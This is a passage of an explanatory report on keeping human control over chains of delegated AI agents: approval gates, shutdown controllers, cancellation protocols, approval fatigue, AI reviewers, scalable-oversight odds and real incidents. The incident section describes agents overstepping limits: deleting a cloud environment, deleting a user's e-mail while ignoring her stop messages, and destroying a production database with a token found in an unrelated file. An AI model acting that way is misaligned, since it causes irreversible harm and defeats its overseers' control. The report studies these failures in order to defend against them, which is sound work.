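1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
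2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The tool acts only if the gate releases the action. A thread left over from a cancelled run can still submit its refund, but the gate will block it. The gate doesn't fix the frameworks' flaws, but those flaws no longer matter for actions that go through it. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure that the six frameworks had shown, and the 1,200 live runs produced no leaks with the gate in place. It also held back the parallel action on Temporal.

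The main advantage for a delegation chain is that a stop has to reach only the gate, however many agents are above it. This would require the harness to give every subagent the same run identifier. If the refund subagent started a helper under a new identifier, cancelling the original run wouldn't block the helper's refunds. Khan's tests didn't involve nested agents, so a developer would need to test whether a stop covers them.

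The gate adds little delay. Khan tested it in 20 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, with every action approved automatically. The conversations lasted about 37 seconds, and the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write (an action that changes something). It didn't refuse any legitimate action. Saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash raises the delay to roughly 7–11 milliseconds, which would still add less than a second in total to 60 refunds.

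Setting it up takes more care than one might expect from these figures. The gate holds only actions that the shop has marked as needing approval, so it releases an unmarked e-mail even while the lamp refund is waiting. If the shop marks the e-mail too, the manager has to approve it separately from the refund, which adds a prompt for each complaint.

The shop also has to name its actions carefully. If it identifies refunds only by order number, a customer with two damaged items in one order will get the first refund, but the gate will refuse the second as a repeat. Someone can at least notice and correct a refusal, whereas a double payment may go undetected. If the subagent instead invents a new name for each attempt, the gate can't recognize repeats.

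The gate is reliable only if no action bypasses it, since one forgotten tool can act unchecked. For refunds, the shop could add these checks to the small program that holds its Stripe key, because no agent can issue a refund without going through that program. For other tools, Khan had the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate then fails with an error, which is much easier to spot than an unapproved e-mail. Blocking the network doesn't cover tools that change shared files or pass messages to other programs on the same computer, so these need separate restrictions.

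Khan recommends refusing actions while the gate is unavailable, so an outage blocks every action that depends on it, as with fresh token checks. The gate also has to be correct. Khan's own testing found a bug in which resubmitting a held action without the approval flag released it, and a later approval could then release it again. Khan fixed the bug and used formal proofs and exhaustive tests to check a model of the gate's core logic and the code itself.

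The gate cannot stop a refund it has already released. Some payments also take effect in stages, such as reserving money on a card and then collecting it. If the manager approves the first stage and rejects the second, the reservation stays in place until someone cancels it.

### Shutting down the agents themselves

Even when refunds are blocked, the agents can keep reading customer data, using paid computing time and planning work around refunds that will never happen. Shutting them down requires a record of which agents and tasks exist.

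Orphaned work predates AI agents. Khan notes that software which calls functions on other computers has had it for about forty years. One answer is structured concurrency, a rule that no task may outlive the block of code that started it. If the orchestrator starts three subagents inside such a block, cancelling the block sends a cancellation to each of them. The block can't end until all three have, so once it has ended, none of them is still running. Trio, a Python library, works this way, and the languages Kotlin and Swift have similar features.

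Structured concurrency works well for deep delegation because cancelling a block also cancels every block nested inside it. But if the program can't interrupt a tool, the block can't end until the tool finishes, so the manager gets an accurate report later instead of a false one immediately. Khan adds that the rule covers only cancellation, not approval pauses or repeated actions, and that adopting it would mean rewriting the existing frameworks. The rule also covers only what runs inside the program, so cancelling a block wouldn't stop a reminder e-mail that a subagent had already scheduled on another service.

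In *Safe AI Evaluation*, which concerns the safe testing of AI agents, Lu (2026) describes a broader design called "coordinated shutdown." Before anything goes wrong, the environment is already recording all the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved. The agents can't alter this record. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, switch off schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.

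The order in which components are stopped can matter. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The shop might have a backup like this, which restarts the refund job if the refund subagent goes silent. The controller then has to disable the backup before stopping the subagent, or the refunds will start again. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

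A separate verifier then checks for remaining processes, waiting tasks and permissions that still work. It doesn't need to understand refunds, because checking whether a program is running is much easier than doing the program's job. Lu recommends running these checks after an urgent shutdown so that they don't delay it. The verifier would have caught the false reports in Joshi's harness if it had checked the running command rather than the harness's message.

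Lu offers no measurements, and the design depends heavily on its records. If they are incomplete, the controller may miss some tasks or have to stop unrelated ones to be safe. Revoking access provides some protection, because a task missing from the records can still lose its access to Stripe. The design also assumes that one organization controls everything in the chain, which is realistic for a test environment but often not for a business that hires outside agents.

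### Asking another company's agent to stop

Suppose the shop uses a refund agent from a vendor. The manager's cancel button can't directly stop an agent running on the vendor's computers, so her software has to send a cancel request. The two main protocols for such connections both define this request, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

According to the A2A specification, an agent that receives a cancellation request will try to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed". If the task has already finished, or the agent doesn't support cancelling at that stage, it returns an error. Otherwise it returns the task's updated status. If a shop asks a vendor to handle refunds and the vendor passes them to a subcontractor, that status covers only the shop's task with the vendor.

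The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate cancellation rules for short and long jobs. When an ordinary request is cancelled, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but doesn't require, that the server stop processing it and free its resources. Long jobs use an optional extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, under which the server must acknowledge a cancellation but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may continue to show as "working" and may end as "completed".

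The extension also allows the client (here, the shop's software) to delete its record of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This saves storage, but it is the wrong choice for refunds because Lu's shutdown controller needs that record to find out what is still running. The shop's software should store the task's identifier and keep checking the task's status until the vendor's server reports that the task has ended.

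These promises are weak for good reasons. A job can finish while the cancellation is still in transit. Stopping a job halfway can leave records inconsistent, such as when Stripe has paid a refund that the vendor hasn't recorded. A protocol can't force another company's server to do anything, so a stronger promise might only be less honest. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, which documents the tools for Ruby programmers, describes the same approach inside a server. The software doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check whether someone has cancelled it.

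The shop's cancellation request obliges the vendor to reply, and the vendor's own request obliges its subcontractor to reply, but neither requires anyone to stop issuing refunds. In its contract, the shop could require the vendor to pass cancellations on, confirm when the work has ended and list every refund issued in the meantime. These terms would help the manager find out what happened and claim compensation, but they wouldn't stop a refund already under way.

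She has more control if the vendor's agent never holds the Stripe key. The agent would then have to send each refund to the shop's own gate, where the manager could cancel the run without the vendor's cooperation. The vendor's agents might keep working for a while, but they couldn't pay out any more of the shop's money.

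## Human time and attention at the top of the chain

The shop's gate can hold a refund until the manager decides, but deciding takes her time. Every agent that can ask for approval uses some of that time, and adding agents doesn't give her more.

### Sixty decisions an hour

Suppose the shop gets busier and each of the three subagents starts four helpers. If each of the 12 helpers asks for approval five times an hour, the manager gets 60 requests an hour about work she didn't watch. She has one minute for each if she does nothing else. If each of the 12 then started four helpers that asked as often, the bottom layer alone would send her 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds.

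A proper check might take two minutes, because she has to open the complaint and compare it with the order. At that speed she can handle 30 requests an hour. If every helper waits for her answer, the whole team slows to her pace. Six helpers would keep her fully busy, so the other six would only make the queue longer.

Waiting agents do no harm, but they defeat the purpose of having 12, so the manager will feel pressure to decide faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a failure reveals it.

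A human manager can approve requests by habit, which leaves the intervention point in the design but makes it ineffective. She can approve many requests at once, which moves the intervention point to an earlier or later moment. She can also hand the decisions to another model, which moves the intervention point to that model and adds a layer between her and the action.

### Approving by habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when a decision seems worth their attention.

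More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. At 60 requests an hour, the shop manager would pass 50 prompts in under an hour.

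The testers had no project of their own at risk, so people guarding their own business might do better. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace manual approval with an AI reviewer as the default. On the other hand, each tester followed a single session, while the manager would judge requests from 12 agents at once.

### Losing the skill to judge

Tiredness passes after a break, but an overseer can also lose the knowledge that makes her judgment useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that as a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and so is least prepared for the rare cases in which the system needs help. For example, a manager who spent years answering complaints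 can often recognize a doubtful one at a glance, but a successor who has only ever approved refunds may not be able to.

This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from settings fairly unlike the shop's. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which is weak evidence that a person would miss a bad refund. Its evidence on software developers is closer to the shop's situation. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents lost familiarity with the code they had to review, and they assumed the agents would follow their plans.

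One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs its user to authorize a step in a plan already under way. They also describe a possible feedback loop, which they haven't measured. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim.

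Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. The shop could do this with fake refund requests that the gate never releases. But this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff rather than give them a rest.

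### Approving in bulk

The simplest way to approve in bulk is to grant a standing permission. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off altogether. A standing permission removes the intervention point for every action it covers, including actions the user did not foresee.

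Batch review leaves the person with more control. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. For refunds, the gate would have to hold the whole batch until the manager had looked at it.

She could also check only a sample. Suppose an hour's batch contains 60 refunds, 20 of them for parcels that were merely late. If she picks five at random and checks each properly, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one late parcel, and she spends ten minutes instead of the two hours it would take to check all 60. If only one refund in the batch is wrong, her chance of finding it is 8%. Sampling works better for faults that repeat. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are weaker checks on one another, but their mistakes are easier to find in a sample.

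A third possibility is to approve the rules instead of the actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research leader's e-mail, with dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of delegating, while reviewing overall patterns afterwards would be too coarse to protect something like a confidential message. They propose that the research leader set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect what happened and refine the rules for the next round.

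In the shop, the manager might allow refunds for damaged goods up to $100, require her approval for larger refunds, and have the harness pause the job after 40 refunds. If 10% of requests fell outside the rules, she would make six decisions an hour instead of 60 and could spend ten minutes on each. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people may take this kind of decision more seriously.

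The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues don't test it. They recognize that the rules may be badly specified or mistranslated for the agent, or that the agent may not comply. In a chain, the shop would also have to enforce the important rules as permissions.

### What experienced users do

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, but this may not mean that they have stopped paying attention. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.)

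Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and users don't need to approve every step.

The news site The Decoder read the same figures more skeptically, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings are defensible, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left 91% of turns uninterrupted.

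The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. The data don't show how many faults they missed, or whether they stepped in before the commit point, so it is plausible that the interruptions were "purposeful", but this hasn't been tested directly.

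This strategy is also meant for watching one agent. With 12 helpers running in the background, the manager would have to know which one to interrupt.

Agents can reduce the demand on people's attention by stopping themselves to ask questions when they need help. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only if the question reaches a person, and Claude Code's subagents can't ask the user directly.

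Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But nearly half of all the actions involved software engineering, where a saved version can often restore earlier work. The shop's agents mostly send e-mails and pay out money, so people who approved only the irreversible actions would still have to review a much larger share.

### Faults that people don't notice

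Even an attentive overseer has to recognize a fault. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities about AI and agents. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents carrying out a task in ways the user hadn't expected or wanted. They sorted these into 23 categories, then asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios based on them.

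Participants generally expected the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories). These included bypassing security controls, taking serious actions without asking, and delegating beyond what the user had authorized, for example by giving subagents excessive permissions. The ratings are opinions about scenarios, so they don't measure how often users miss such failures, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. People may also judge a failure to be severe partly because it is hard to notice.

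Only 36 of the 73 participants gave a specific example when asked to describe a failure from memory. After reading the scenarios, participants reported having experienced failures of every category. A manager who relies on memory may therefore watch for too few kinds of failure.

The most common longer-term response to a failure was to change the agent's instructions. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one favored new instructions or manual checks. Those remedies make sense with one agent, but in a chain, instructions are the remedy most likely to be lost as work is passed down, and manual checks add work for the person at the top.

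Good displays can make some faults easier to spot. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a researcher checked an analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. One line should rise as the other falls, so if they don't, something has gone wrong at an earlier step. But some errors leave the plot looking plausible. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

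A similar display for the manager could compare the number of refunds with the number of complaints coded as damage. If it showed 60 refunds and 40 damage complaints, she would see the problem in seconds. She would not see it if the agent had refunded the wrong 40 customers, because the numbers would match.

Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when failures are rare. They also warn that an overseer without real control can become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she could not have prevented.

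### Disagreement over when to interrupt

Software could watch the agents and call the manager only when she needed to step in. To build this trigger, developers need examples of the right moments to interrupt. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators read the same record of an agent taking 56 actions to fix a software bug. Working separately with the same written guidelines, they marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider or clarify what it was doing.

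The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never flagged the same action, and two of them flagged the same action only six times. Had they chosen at random, at least two would have flagged the same action about four times. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. When two annotators flagged the same action, they often disagreed about what kind of intervention it needed.

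The exact figure comes from one run and three people, so it could easily change. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it needed help. They would probably agree more about an obviously dangerous action, such as deleting a customer database.

Modgil tested automatic triggers on the same run, with poor results. A small language model acting as judge never triggered an intervention. A larger one flagged 6 actions in one run and 13 in another with the same setup. A trigger based on an estimate of the agent's "frustration" fired almost constantly once the estimate became high. Modgil at first blamed the agents for not recovering, but later found that the monitor could not register a recovery. The correction doesn't affect the disagreement among the annotators.

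If people disagree this much, a trigger trained on one person's choices will mostly learn that person's habits. Developers could collect many people's judgments and have the trigger report what share of those people would step in. The shop could more easily base triggers on facts that don't depend on taste, such as the size of a refund, the number of refunds already issued, or whether the next action is irreversible. These would miss an agent that was merely confused, but the manager would know what they covered.

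### AI reviewers as another layer

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an AI reviewer by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. Simple actions, such as reading a file, went ahead without review. A model quickly screened riskier actions and reasoned at length only about those that looked suspicious. A blocked agent had to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stopped the agent and called in a person.

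In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It did somewhat worse on real cases in which agents had gone beyond what the user wanted, where the earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would mean about one false alarm every four hours at 60 requests an hour.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwriting the project's history. The shop manager's "clear the complaints" could be misread in the same way.

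The reviewer and the agents it reviews are all Claude models, so their errors are likely to overlap. Anthropic reduces one source of overlap by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. The disadvantage is that a reviewer like this in the shop would see a refund for order 1182 but not the customer's complaint.

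People and the AI reviewer also missed some of the same commands. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through in the experiment, the testers caught six, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired person clicking through prompts adds very little to this reviewer. Someone who opens the complaint adds more because she uses evidence that the reviewer doesn't have.

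Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction looks like a message from the user, so everything it asks for seems authorized. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check a task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The reviewer also reads the subagent's full record of actions when it finishes, but can only attach a warning to the results. By then, an e-mail or refund may be past its commit point.

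The AI reviewer was also associated with less harm in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also rely on a model's grading of the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

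That advice brings back Bainbridge's problem. If the reviewer handles everything routine, the manager sees only the rare difficult cases and gets little practice for them. She may also struggle to find out how good a vendor's reviewer is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agents used tools, but only six clearly described where people or rules could interrupt the agents, and only four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent it checked. Developers may have controls they don't describe publicly, but a buyer can't count on them.

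### Reviewers of reviewers

If people can't check an AI reviewer's work, another AI could. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies an ambitious version of this idea, in which a weaker trusted model oversees a stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, because a model that fools its overseer would then oversee the next model.

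They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and rated their skill with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score is *d* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but it also means that more steps have to go right. Take a case in which the final model is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and overseers have a 200-point advantage against equally capable opponents. With *n* equal steps, the gap at each one is 500/*n* − 200, which gives:

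| Steps | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps work best here, but even with two, oversight usually fails. If overseers had no built-in advantage, splitting the work into more steps would only lower the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for their four games at a 400-point gap in general ability. The rates were 51.7% for debates in front of a judge, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape attempt. They fall further for stronger models. The team calculated these figures from the results of single games and didn't run whole chains of overseers.

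The shop's situation is better in two ways. Its agents mostly make mistakes, whereas the opponents in these games were trying to win. Its reviewers can also all examine the same refund, so only one of them needs to catch a mistake. The multiplication applies when the manager trusts one reviewer only because another vouched for it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in its operation. They must also be able to reverse, override or disregard those outputs, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely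 on the system too much.

The shop's refund agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories, but a similar chain that sorted job applications would be high-risk. Its provider would have to make oversight work at every layer where a decision about an applicant could go wrong. Article 14 sets no limit, however, on how many decisions one person may face in an hour. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance rules in general for including little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

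The article also doesn't require a person to approve every action. Baum and colleagues argue that rules set in advance may satisfy it, as long as the rules specify when a person must step in while the system is running. Under that reading, a provider could design a system in which a person makes six careful decisions an hour instead of 60 hurried ones.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most of the high-risk uses it lists from August 2, 2026, and to AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Providers can check the Act's current consolidated text for the dates that apply to them.

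## Company incidents examined layer by layer

The refund shop is an invented example, and most of the evidence so far comes from experiments. The four incidents below are real cases in which money or data was at stake and people either tried to intervene or had no time to. Each account covers what the layers were, where the commit point was, and who could see, refuse, stop or undo the action. The first involved no AI, so it shows how much can go wrong in a chain of ordinary automation.

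### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US securities regulator set out its findings, the fault was in a program called SMARS. This program received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

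Knight had just installed new code in SMARS to handle a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, without retesting the function. In the days before August 1, 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Orders with the flag that reached this server started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

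Orders passed from the customer through Knight's order systems and SMARS to the exchange. The commit point was each trade, because once a child order was filled, Knight generally had to trade again, at whatever price the market offered, to get rid of the position. SMARS produced over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, or about 19,000 per order.

Staff had a chance to see the fault before it cost Knight any money. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

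After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades behind the position were coming from. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had checks for erroneous orders in three systems above SMARS, but too few in SMARS itself. The parent orders were genuine, so the upper checks had no errors to detect. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions eventually totaled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate and were all held in that account, they passed the limit within a second.

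Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Unlike the rollback, disconnecting SMARS would not have required a correct diagnosis.

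The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or monitoring the e-mails could have averted the losses. It also criticized Knight for fixing earlier problems too narrowly. Ten months before, a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data after an exercise. Knight changed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

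### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to its coding agent, Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let Kiro make some changes in December 2025, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A Reuters report in The Standard places the outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

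Amazon didn't deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, but it replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also called the interruption brief and extremely limited. Only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working, and no customer contacted the company about it.

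Some employees disagreed. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". The word "outages" includes an alleged second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

This chain had three layers: the engineer, Kiro and the cloud environment. The deletion was the commit point, and apparently the only way to undo it was to rebuild the environment, which would explain the 13 hours. Gizmodo reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that this engineer had broader permissions. Those permissions seem to have let the deletion bypass the approval step, where someone could have refused it. It is unclear from public accounts whether the engineer saw the proposed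 deletion before it ran.

The two explanations are largely compatible. The agent chose a drastic repair, and its permissions let it proceed without anyone else's review. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but blaming the access settings doesn't settle whether an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts another person just above the commit point.

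A second dispute, about Amazon's shopping website, concerns an agent that only gave advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious failures in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

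Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, a person took the final step and did not catch the error. An engineer reading the wiki page directly might have noticed how old it was, but the agent's answer may not have made this clear.

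### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using the personal agent OpenClaw to sort her e-mail. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

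The agent deleted more than 200 e-mails. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was missing from the resulting summary (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The agent posted its commands in the chat on Yue's phone, so she could see what was happening. One came with a note about trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She told the agent, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

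The program's release notes suggest that the messages failed because OpenClaw treats only certain exact phrases as commands to stop. A version dated the day after Yue's post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases and allowed punctuation after them, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but the additions closely match two of her messages. Before the change, the harness probably handled her messages as ordinary conversation, which the busy agent had to read and obey.

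The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my e-mail" might not work. A frightened user is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so a large red button in the chat would help her more.

The losses may not have been permanent. Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash folder for 30 days, so if the agent moved them there, Yue had about a month to restore them before the real commit point, although she would not have known this from the chat.

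The agent later apologized and promised not to do it again. But the promise is only more text in the agent's history, and the next compaction could remove it, just as an earlier one removed the instruction.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

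The agent used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file to send Railway one request. Within nine seconds, the live database and the backups that Crane could see were gone. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. Crane told her that he was watching from his computer when it happened. He realized something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down.

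Nothing in the chain blocked the request. The agent had instructions from Cursor and project rules from PocketOS to avoid destructive actions, but both were only text that the model could fail to follow. The rule Crane quotes was also about commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so its wording didn't cover deleting a database through Railway. Railway's API carried out any request with a valid token without requiring confirmation.

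When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. He treats this list as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that because the model wrote it after the event, in response to a question that invited an admission. The request itself is a better guide to what happened.

The token could do far more than its job required, and Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower ones were available. Crane created it to manage web domains and says Railway didn't warn him that it could also delete data. He claims that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

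They also gave different accounts of the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane relied on, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway recovered the data, but Crane couldn't have known that this was possible or started the recovery himself.

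Crane alerted two senior people at Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS went back to its three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On Sunday he announced the data was back. According to Good Morning America, he and Railway's chief executive both said restoring it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Almost all the delay came before anyone who could undo the deletion started working on it.

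Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same action. After the incident, Railway extended this grace period to its API.

An earlier case suggests that the missing grace period mattered more than the agent. On April 13, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API function while trying to fix a storage conflict. The customer described doing this personally and didn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee didn't mention offsite backups.

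### The comparison grid

| | Knight Capital | Kiro at AWS | OpenClaw inbox | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Customer, order systems, router, exchange | Engineer, agent, cloud environment | User, agent, e-mail service | Founder, agent, hosting provider |
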